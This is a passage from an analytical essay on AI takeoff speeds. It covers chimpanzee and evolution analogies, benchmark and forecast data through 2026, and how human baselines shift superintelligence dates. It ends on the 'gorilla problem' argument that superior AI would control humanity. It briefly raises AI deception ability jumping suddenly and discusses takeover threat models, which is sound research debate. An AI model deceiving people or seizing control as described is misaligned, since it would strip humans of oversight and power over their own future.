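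If this is right, a chimpanzee is a poor model of an AI that is slightly below human level. Chimpanzees are of little use in an office because evolution never selected them for office work. Developers would have spent years making such an AI useful, so it could probably do a large share of a person's job. The forum essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the reply similarly, saying that evolution favours fitness and that intelligence increases only when it happens to help.

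This is less reassuring given Christiano's own premise that abilities nobody is aiming for can change abruptly. Even if AI's usefulness rises smoothly, something else, such as its ability to deceive people, could still jump. He also accepts that abrupt shifts often happen within the training of a single AI, though he doesn't think they happen to AI research as a whole.

### Could developers miss something simple?

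Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) is a detailed response to Christiano. Ngo thinks Christiano's reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that developers will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI. Ngo gave these claims rough probabilities of 50% and 30%, while admitting that both are very hard to define precisely. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 15%. Even if they are closely linked, it can't exceed 30%.

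To assess the claim about chimpanzees, Ngo asked why no other species has advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching. He considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without strong general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise quickly as those other skills improve |
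| It would be useful, but natural selection doesn't favour it directly | 45% | Christiano is right that the human case is special |
| It is too complicated to evolve without those other skills | 15% | New abilities could come quickly once the skills they need are in place |

For the idea that culture is useful only to a species with other strong skills, Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy. If each learner copies a technique correctly with probability p, the technique passes along a chain of this average length before someone gets it wrong:

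- average length = 1/(1 − p)

At 90% accuracy the chain lasts for ten learners, at 95% for 20 and at 99% for 100. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make knowledge last much longer. The curve is steep but continuous, so by itself it explains a rapid rise but not a discontinuity.

One plausible reason natural selection might not favour culture directly is that language is useless to a speaker without a listener who trusts them. But Ngo points out that other helpful behaviour has evolved despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives. He still gives the highest probability to the explanation that selection doesn't favour culture directly, partly because he can imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills.

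Ngo was more doubtful that developers would find every simple improvement. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on their limitations, in 1969. Ngo also suspected that nobody would have predicted how much cultural learning could do for chimpanzees without having seen it before.

An obvious objection is AI Impacts' finding that overlooked ideas rarely cause sudden jumps in other technologies. Ngo answers that modern AI is unusual because an automatic training process does most of the design. He sees three consequences of this.

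The effect of a late discovery may depend on how much computing power is available at the time. Suppose an idea doubles performance, and performance is otherwise proportional to computing power. The idea adds 10 points if it is discovered when performance is 10, and 1,000 points if it is discovered when performance is 1,000. If the idea instead does a job that extra computing power could have done, growth in computing power will smooth out its effect. Ngo guessed that AI had once been in the second situation but was moving towards the first.

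Developers also don't understand the inner workings of a neural network as well as engineers understand a bridge, so they can more easily overlook a simple improvement. And they may be unable to train for exactly what they want. If they train an AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that its skills will carry over, as Ngo says happened with GPT-3, their training is much like natural selection, in that an important ability could appear as a by-product without anyone having continuously improved it.

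One commenter, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, accepts that simple changes probably existed but thinks Ngo's question about developers has little bearing on takeoff speed. The commenter argues that evolution neglected these changes because natural selection favours whatever helps fitness soon, and culture brought little immediate benefit. AI developers aren't selecting for fitness, so they needn't neglect similar changes.

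That seems right about culture, which developers already know is important, but it doesn't rule out some other neglected ability. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He also noted that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than most people expect.

### When learning outlives the learner

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, explains the rise of humans without appealing to any late improvement in the brain. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the prediction, known as the sharp left turn, that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many fields at once while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who make this prediction often use human evolution to support it.

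In most species, an animal learns throughout its life, then dies and takes nearly everything it learned with it. Its genes are the only thing it reliably passes on. Human culture preserves part of what each generation learned, and Pope estimates how much difference this could make:

- 2 brain updates a second × 20 years = about 1.2 billion updates per generation
- if 1 part in 10,000 survives: about 120,000 updates' worth of learning per generation
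- genetic evolution: 1 update per generation

Culture therefore advances about 100,000 times faster than genes, even if almost all learning is lost. The estimate is crude because it treats one update to a brain as equal to one round of natural selection. Chimpanzees also learn some techniques from each other, so our ancestors already had some culture. But these two problems together could shrink the gap a thousandfold without changing the conclusion.

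On this account, individual brains could have improved smoothly throughout, and progress sped up sharply because a vast amount of learning that used to be lost began to accumulate.

Pope thinks AI development contains no comparable waste. Developers use most of their computing power for one large training run, not for millions of small models that they then delete. He also mentions a method in which an inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer process that shaped it. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computing.

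Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks more like the deaths of Pope's animals. But the largest models use several times as much computing as their predecessors. If each uses four times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together used only about a third as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work would help, but it couldn't produce a change nearly as large as the one from genes to culture. Language models also start with a huge written record of what people have learned, so they don't have to invent culture first.

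Pope describes two ways a fast takeoff could still happen. AIs could do more and more of the research that improves AI, or they could seek out new data that teaches them useful skills. He expects both to cause a smaller relative jump than culture did.

His account leaves open one possible source of a similar gain. An AI that works with millions of users may solve new problems in each conversation, but most of what it learns is lost when the conversation ends. If developers found a reliable way to combine what it learns across conversations, progress might accelerate. But they can already save some of it as training data, so the gain may come gradually.

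Yudkowsky considered the cultural explanation ten years before Pope and accepted part of it. He agreed that the Moon landing is poor evidence about a single human brain, because humans are numerous and can share knowledge. But he doubted that humans have gained all they could from sharing knowledge. He suggested that we might be only 1% of the way over the knowledge-sharing threshold, since AIs could copy skills exactly.

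Yudkowsky also points out the opposite possibility, that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little could matter more than everything afterwards. He then asks why the printing press had such large effects if the gain from culture came all at once. Printing came thousands of years after writing, so it is reasonable evidence that better ways to share knowledge can still make a large difference. It doesn't show that the next improvement will make as much difference as language did.

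### Soares and Byrnes

Nate Soares popularised the term "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some AI to eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in its most impressive skills. He compares this to the Moon landing, which people achieved without natural selection for rocket engineering.

This argument draws the opposite conclusion from Christiano's point. If natural selection never favoured rocketry, human brains must have a general ability that works far outside the conditions in which it evolved. An AI might acquire such an ability while its developers train it for something else. Pope answers that human generality came mostly from science, which extended what people could learn from one field to the next over many generations.

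Both explanations are partly right. A child born to hunter-gatherers can grow up to be an engineer with the right schooling, which supports Soares's view. But engineers needed centuries of physics done by other people to reach the Moon, so their success doesn't show that an individual mind can suddenly master every field.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training but still thinks a large change could be ahead. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he emphasises that humanity created language, science and technology without a finished record to learn from. People came up with ideas, judged whether they made sense and built on the good ones. An AI trained on the results may not have acquired the ability that produced them.

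Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that this ability will come from a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain. He guesses that getting from its first impressive version to superintelligence might take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research. If so, we could infer little from progress in today's models about how suddenly the new kind would arrive.

This argument avoids Pope's objection because it doesn't rely on a comparison with chimpanzees. But the long wait for farming shows how slowly the ability can work, so Byrnes's argument requires the AI to run much faster than people or in very many copies. Today's models may also have more of the ability than he allows, since they have already written mathematical proofs without an entirely new kind of learning.

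### What rose, and how suddenly

Whether the human rise was sudden depends on what we measure.

| What is measured | Change in the human line | Shape of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | About fourfold in five million years | Gradual |
| Individuals on simple tests | Little difference from apes on physical problems at age two and a half, a large one in copying others | Modest overall |
| Individuals after years of teaching | Most people can learn algebra; no ape has | Large, but nobody knows how suddenly it came |
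| Population | From perhaps five million to eight billion in 12,000 years | Abrupt |
| Control of the environment | From local effects to deciding the fate of whole forests and species | Abrupt, and mostly recent |

A fourfold increase in brain size over 250,000 generations of 20 years each comes to average growth of about one part in 180,000 per generation. The human population grew much faster. If about five million people were alive when farming began and a billion in 1800, the population doubled roughly every 1,500 years in between. It then doubled about every 74 years until it reached eight billion in 2022.

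Yudkowsky's five steps use more than one of these measures. Steps 1 and 2 describe a small change in brains, while the vast gain in step 3 is usually a gain in what humanity can do. A threshold seems necessary if we compare the change in brains with the Moon landing, which was the work of a civilisation. If we compare individuals instead, a modest change in brains goes with a modest difference on simple tests, and there is no jump to explain.

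The best remaining evidence for a threshold is that no amount of teaching has enabled an ape to learn algebra. This compares individual apes with individual humans, so culture alone can't explain the difference. But it doesn't show that the ability emerged in a jump, because nobody can test the extinct species in between. *Homo erectus*, for example, might have been able to learn a little arithmetic from a good teacher.

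We also have to decide what "a short time" means for AI. Five million years is a little under 1% of the roughly 550 million years since complex animals became common. For AI, 1% of the 70 years since research began is about eight months, but 1% of all the computing researchers have ever used is less than three days' worth at the current rate, if the total grows fourfold a year. Both measures are reasonable, so even someone who accepts the analogy can't use it to say how long the jump would take.

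### AI progress up to September 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Date | Score | Average gain per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 9 |
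| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 |

Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score at those rates gives a prediction of 165 or 166 for Astra. Astra scored one or two points higher, a difference of less than two months of progress. A jump equal to ten years of progress would have added about 150 points.

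The index began to rise faster in 2024, around the time developers started training models to reason at length before answering. This fairly simple change made a large difference in mathematics and programming, and it may be an example of the kind of improvement that Ngo thought developers could overlook. If it caused the acceleration, it made the index's line steeper without a visible break.

An index like this can hide jumps in particular abilities because it combines many tests. It also covers only tested abilities, and the shape of its curve depends on the choice of scale.

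Results on ARC-AGI-3 are very different. The benchmark tests whether an AI can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The best score among leading models was 0.50% around its release in March (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

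The evolution argument predicts this sort of leap, but the test was new in March, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. Ability can also improve for years while scores stay close to zero, just as a student who gets better at arithmetic every year may still score zero on every calculus exam until the last one.

We can allow for this by looking at odds instead of percentages. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds rose from about 1 to 199 in March to 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They roughly tripled every month over both intervals. Three scores aren't enough to establish a trend, but these are compatible with very fast, continuous progress. On the Elo scale used in chess, tripling the odds corresponds to a gain of about 190 points, which took chess programs three or four years.

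Scores also depend on the test conditions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point difference came from the tools around it, much as a person's result depends on whether they may take notes.

Developers also had more reason to work on this kind of problem once the test existed. Christiano's account predicts rapid progress when people start aiming for a skill they had neglected, as in the dog breeder example. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from such efforts and how much from better general ability.

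AI went from almost complete failure to well over half marks on one kind of task, ARC-AGI-3, in six months, while overall progress, as measured by the index, stayed close to its trend. This fits Christiano's view somewhat better than the idea of a threshold in general intelligence, because crossing such a threshold should have improved performance on many tasks at once.

But AI may not have reached the threshold yet. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 50% chance that a threshold existed, and a 40% chance that AI would reach it by September 2026 if it did. Seeing no general jump by then should lower their estimate that it exists from 50% to 37.5%. Stronger evidence for a threshold would be a sudden rise in scores well above trend on many unrelated tests, without a similar increase in computing power or any special training for those tests.

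## How the baseline changes the date and length of takeoff

Two people can agree on how fast AI is improving and still disagree by ten years about when it will be superintelligent, because one may define superintelligence as far outdoing an expert and the other as outdoing humanity as a whole.

### One curve, many dates

In this invented example, an AI's research output equals one expert's at month 0 and doubles every four months. Output means the useful results of all the copies that its developer runs. If superintelligence requires B times an expert's output, the AI gets there after:

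- months = 4 × log₂(B)

The AI reaches eight times an expert's output at month 12. It matches 10,000 experts at about month 53, and 8 billion people after about 11 years, if we generously count everyone alive as an expert. Takeoff from one expert to superintelligence therefore lasts one year if superintelligence begins at eight times an expert's output, and about 11 years if it begins at the output of all humanity.

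The length of a takeoff also depends on which human level it is measured from. If an ordinary researcher produces a tenth as much as an expert, the AI reached the ordinary researcher's level 13 months before month 0, so measuring from that level adds 13 months to each of these takeoffs.

Two other choices change the dates even more.

| Baseline | Output proportional to group size | Output grows as the square root of group size | Proportional, and human output doubles yearly |
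|---|---|---|---|
| 8 experts | Month 12 | Month 6 | Month 18 |
| 10,000 experts | Month 53 | Month 27 | Month 80 |
| 8 billion people | Month 132 | Month 66 | Month 197 |

If a group's output grows with the square root of its size, 10,000 experts produce only 100 times as much as one, so the AI needs half as many doublings to match them. The AI's copies might coordinate just as badly, but the example already accounts for that because it measures their combined output rather than their number.

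The last column uses a moving baseline. The AI's output doubles three times a year, so if people's output with their tools doubles once a year, the AI's lead doubles twice a year, or every six months. If human output also doubled every four months, the AI would never get ahead.

These dates hold only if the AI's doubling time stays the same. Many forecasters expect it to shrink, because better AIs would speed up AI research. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth would in theory become infinite on a particular date, though in practice some obstacle would slow it first. Other forecasters expect each improvement to be harder than the last. The next table shows what happens to the same invented AI if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more, with group output proportional to size and human output fixed.

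| Baseline | Doublings get 10% shorter | Doublings stay at 4 months | Doublings get 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 experts | Month 11 | Month 12 | Month 13 |
| 10,000 experts | Month 30 | Month 53 | Month 102 |
| 8 billion people | Month 39 | Month 132 | Month 880 |

The AI goes from matching 10,000 experts to matching all of humanity in nine months if doublings get shorter, but takes about 65 years if they get longer. The choice of baseline therefore matters least to people who expect an intelligence explosion and most to people who expect diminishing returns. But the three AIs reach eight times an expert's output within about two months of each other, so it would be hard to tell who was right from the first year of data. Genewein and colleagues similarly warn that it is hard to measure early on whether the forces speeding up research will outpace those slowing it down.

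We can't use the chimpanzee margin to date takeoff until we choose a unit for measuring it. For example, the margin could require an AI to be as far ahead of one expert in research output as humans are ahead of chimpanzees.

| Measure of the human lead | Size of the lead | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Research output, as a difference | One expert's output | Month 4 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | About 2.2 times | Month 5 |
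| Energy harvested, including food | About 20 times | Month 17 |
| Research output, as a ratio | Infinite, because chimpanzees do no research | Never |

Neurons and energy are not units of research, so applying their ratios to an AI's research output is arbitrary. Using research output itself gives an answer of either four months or never, depending on whether we measure the gap in output as a difference or a ratio.

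### How a smooth rise can look sudden

People often judge an AI by whether it wins. In chess, two players with the same Elo rating each have an expected score of 0.50 per game. A 400-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.91, and another 400 points raises it only to 0.99. A program that gained 400 points every year would score almost nothing against the same opponent for years, then go from 0.09 to 0.91 in two years, drawing level halfway through.

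The same thing can happen in research. Suppose the hypothetical AI competes for contracts with a team of 10,000 experts, and its odds of winning each contract equal its output divided by theirs. A lead of 400 Elo points then requires ten times the team's output, and the AI takes about 13 months to increase its output tenfold.

| Month | AI's output as a share of the team's | Contracts the AI wins |
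|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 10% | 9% |
| 53 | 100% | 50% |
| 66 | 1,000% | 91% |
| 80 | 10,000% | 99% |

The AI's output doubled every four months throughout, but an observer who saw only the contracts would notice almost nothing for more than two years and then see the team lose most of its business in the next three.

Luck matters less in some contests. If the better bid always wins, an AI goes from winning no contests to winning all of them as its output rises from 10% below the team's to 10% above, which takes only about five weeks in the example.

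The AI appears to jump past a single expert around month 0 and past 10,000 experts around month 53. Steady progress would therefore look like a series of sudden victories over larger and larger groups. The consequences can still be sudden, since a firm that loses nine contracts in ten may close. But a measure that keeps rising after the AI starts to win would better show whether its ability jumped.

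### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of "AGI" differ by more than twenty years. The late dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April and May survey of the institute's panel. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The AI is compared with professionals at their 2025 standard, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

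Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two questions about general AI. In the easier one, a "weakly general AI" must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also resolve ambiguous sentences, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The harder question requires passing a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high scores on academic and programming tests, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

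The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, names several milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The most recent forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026).

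| Forecast | Human baseline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Test judges and an above-average pupil | August 2028 (as of July 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | Test judges and fixed test scores | October 2032 (as of July 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in each job | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
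| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | A team of the world's best researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The top expert in each field | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

The median year of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert on the panel gave that an 80% chance, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Under the same condition, the panel put a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, so AGI becomes more likely than not by roughly 2057. The 40% and 2057 figures are approximate because they combine medians from different answers as if one person had given them all.

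None of the five milestones requires an AI to far exceed the human baseline. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for superintelligence, which requires a wide margin over the best humans. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi calls both the Superhuman AI Researcher and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI forms of superintelligence. If one forecast puts superintelligence in 2027 and another puts it later, the difference may come only from their definitions.

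### Definitions or beliefs?

Comparing forecasts from the same group is one way to isolate the effect of a definition. Metaculus's two dates are about four years apart, although the forecasters on the two questions are probably similar. The difference may partly come from the model car test, since 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that robotics is behind other kinds of AI. The article also says that the definition is too easy in one respect, because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights. An AI could therefore pass every test on Metaculus's list and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

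The choice of definition matters less in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The group expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to speed up the work that leads to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so its dates for the two are close together, as in the column of the invented example where doublings get shorter.

Different groups of forecasters can also give dates years apart when the definition is the same. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, a nine-year spread that can't be due to the definition.

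New evidence can change a date just as much. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months, with the milestone unchanged. He changed it mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to three times the historical one, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

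Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods rely on much of the same evidence, including what AI companies say about their own staff, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The forecast moved three years because of one rough estimate, so it could also move back. Zvi, using the same milestone and much of the same evidence, put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

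The difference between 2050 and 2027 is the hardest to explain. The baseline can't explain it, because the 2050 date is for beating the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks, which is easier than the 2027 standard of beating the top expert at virtually all tasks.

Other parts of the panel's definition do make its date later. If a Top-Expert-Dominating AI cost 1,000 times as much as human labour when it arrived, its cost would have to fall 200-fold to meet the panel's limit. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls about fourfold a year, so this would take just under four years. Companies might also delay selling the system, and panellists might take time to agree that it meets the definition.

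A larger difference may be that Lifland and colleagues assume nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. The panel's question doesn't, so a forecaster who expected a 20-year pause could reasonably answer 2050 while agreeing with them on every technical question. The published medians don't show how many panellists thought this way.

The timing of the surveys explains less. In April, around when the panel answered, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. This milestone comes before AGI, but he clearly already expected much faster progress than the panel did. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different beliefs about how AI will progress, including whether anyone will stop it, with definitions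 accounting for only a few years of it.

The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could do with 80% success would take people 3.4 hours. By May, before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the panel was too cautious here, its later dates may be too cautious as well, though the measurement covers only software tasks.

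### Whose time a time horizon measures

These task lengths come from METR's time horizon, which many forecasts use. METR asks people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve to its successes and failures. With t for the time a person needs, the curve has the form:

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

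Here b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the chance is one half when t equals h. Both t and h measure how long a human takes, so an AI with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in ten minutes or spend all night on it.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only about three hours, so it was much less dependable than a good engineer on a day's work.

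The human baseline is one person working alone, so the horizon is little evidence of how an AI compares with a group. A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would mean the AI completes half of the tasks that take one person a year. It wouldn't show that the AI can match 2,000 people working for an hour, or 10,000 experts working for ten years, because neither group does the same kind of work as a single person.

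A model's horizon also doesn't reflect how many copies are running. If one developer runs 100 copies of a model and another runs a million, both models have the same horizon, but the larger operation might produce 10,000 times as much. In the invented example, a factor of 10,000 separates month 0 from month 53.

The kind of task matters almost as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and about four hours on the company work.

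Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the shorter figures are the ones that matter. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where tasks are messier than on a benchmark. At OpenAI, he says, the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This is good evidence against using benchmark horizons to measure how long AI can work unsupervised in a company. It doesn't directly contradict the estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, because an AI can save researchers a lot of time by doing thousands of short tasks.

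The AI Futures Project has also become less reliant on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to measure uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. With u for uplift today, U for the uplift an Automated Coder would provide and d for the doubling time:

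- months until an Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which together imply a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.2, the top of the range in a METR experiment, the wait would be 33 months. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in a survey, but AI Futures Project suspects that they overestimated it.

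Uplift compares engineers who have AI with engineers who don't, so its human baseline is clear. But a high uplift doesn't show that AI can work alone. If the AI does 95% of a job instantly and a person must do the rest, engineers work 20 times faster, but the company still needs them.

### Milestones that avoid a human baseline

Some writers would rather stop arguing about what counts as human level. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between these ideas mattered little while AI was far from all of them. AI now meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others'. Because its abilities are so uneven, it could meet the hardest definition years after it met the easiest.

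Toner suggests naming the change we care about. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion could forecast fully automated AI research, and someone worried about jobs could forecast AI that is as adaptable as people. The second forecast still needs a human baseline, but her more vivid examples don't, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. After four years of such growth from today's level, energy use would roughly equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. This milestone would be obvious, but it would come far too late to serve as a warning.

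The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone. If every human suddenly died, these AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely by using robots to run the mines, chip factories and power stations they depend on. In January 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI able to run a power station wouldn't count if it had no robots and people still ran all the power stations. She sees this as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their supply chains within a couple of years of being able to, and people who disagree can make that explicit. She also expects a confusing period in which a few humans still work in the system and nobody knows whether it could run without them.

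Self-sufficiency isn't a measure of intelligence, though. Bacteria are self-sufficient, while an AI that outperformed all of humanity at research might still need people to replace its broken cables. Forecasts of self-sufficient AI and forecasts of superintelligence are therefore not interchangeable.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano uses the world economy as the baseline instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, which the world economy has never sustained. But a slow takeoff by this definition could take just five years from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling. On Bostrom's scale, which measures the time from human level to superintelligence, five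 years would be moderate.

Christiano's definition uses economic output, which economists already measure, rather than a comparison with experts or chimpanzees. But output depends on laws, investment and what people want to buy, so it may not rise until long after AI becomes capable of raising it. Toner adds that AI might transform the world in ways that economic statistics don't capture, so she prefers to measure energy use.

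*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, measures AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution, but does not treat human level as the endpoint. It estimates that an AI research effort starting at the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers would grow at least 25-fold a year on current trends, or fivefold a year in a conservative scenario.

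| Baseline | Growth of 25 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 million human researchers | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| All 8 billion people | 3.5 years | 7.0 years |

Moving the baseline from all researchers to all people adds about two years at the faster rate and four at the slower one. For the hypothetical AI, whose output grows eightfold a year, it adds between two and four years.

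In the invented example, the AI that matches 10,000 experts at month 53 would add only 0.1% to the work of the world's 10 million researchers. It could transform one field if it concentrated there, but hardly anyone would notice a change in science as a whole. It wouldn't match all 10 million researchers until month 93.

Research progress grows more slowly than research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for two kinds of diminishing returns, since discoveries become harder to make and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in a decade but produces only a little over 300 years' worth of progress at current rates, an average speed-up of about 30 times. A century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in effort.

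Slow experiments and scarce equipment would raise that figure, and the paper allows a further factor of ten or so for them. It still concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while clinical trials delayed medicine. The milestone therefore depends on how we average progress across fields. Two hundred years of progress in mathematics and none in medicine might average a century, but patients would see no benefit until the trials were complete.

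## How the baseline changes the argument about risk

Many people want to know when AI will become superintelligent because they expect it to be dangerous from then on. They usually base this expectation on another comparison with apes, this time about power.

### The gorilla problem

A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but people decide whether gorillas have a forest to live in. In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the equivalent worry about AI the "gorilla problem". The argument runs roughly like this:

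1. Humans decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees.
2. They can do so because they are more intelligent.
3. AI will exceed humans in intelligence as humans exceed other apes.
4. AI will therefore decide what happens to humans.

In *AI Risk Management Navigating Myths and Realities*, Campanella (2024) states the second premise in its simplest form, that humans dominate because they have bigger brains. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) call a similar argument the "second species argument" and ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans.

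"Strongly superintelligent" can mean four things. The third premise is about one of them, margin, and the conclusion is about another, control. Most critics attack the second premise because it has to connect margin to control.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He doesn't think AI will pass human intelligence at any single moment, because its abilities are too uneven. He expects it to be far ahead of people at many things by the time it can do everything they can. His version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on an exact human baseline.

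Yudkowsky uses the chimpanzee comparison in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) to answer Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Chollet pointed out that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, yet humans have walked on the Moon. Chollet also argued that every mind depends on its body, surroundings and culture. Yudkowsky answered that this is true of chimpanzees too, and it didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees.

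In these replies, the chimpanzee is a counterexample to the claim that no mind could be far more powerful than another. One case is enough to refute that claim, but not to establish that the more intelligent side always gains control, which the argument from the gorilla problem depends on.

### Leopards, elephants and a sample of one

The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that humans and chimpanzees are only one case. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards but don't dominate them, and are sometimes killed by them. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the same point with elephants, which have not in any sense prevailed over gnats.

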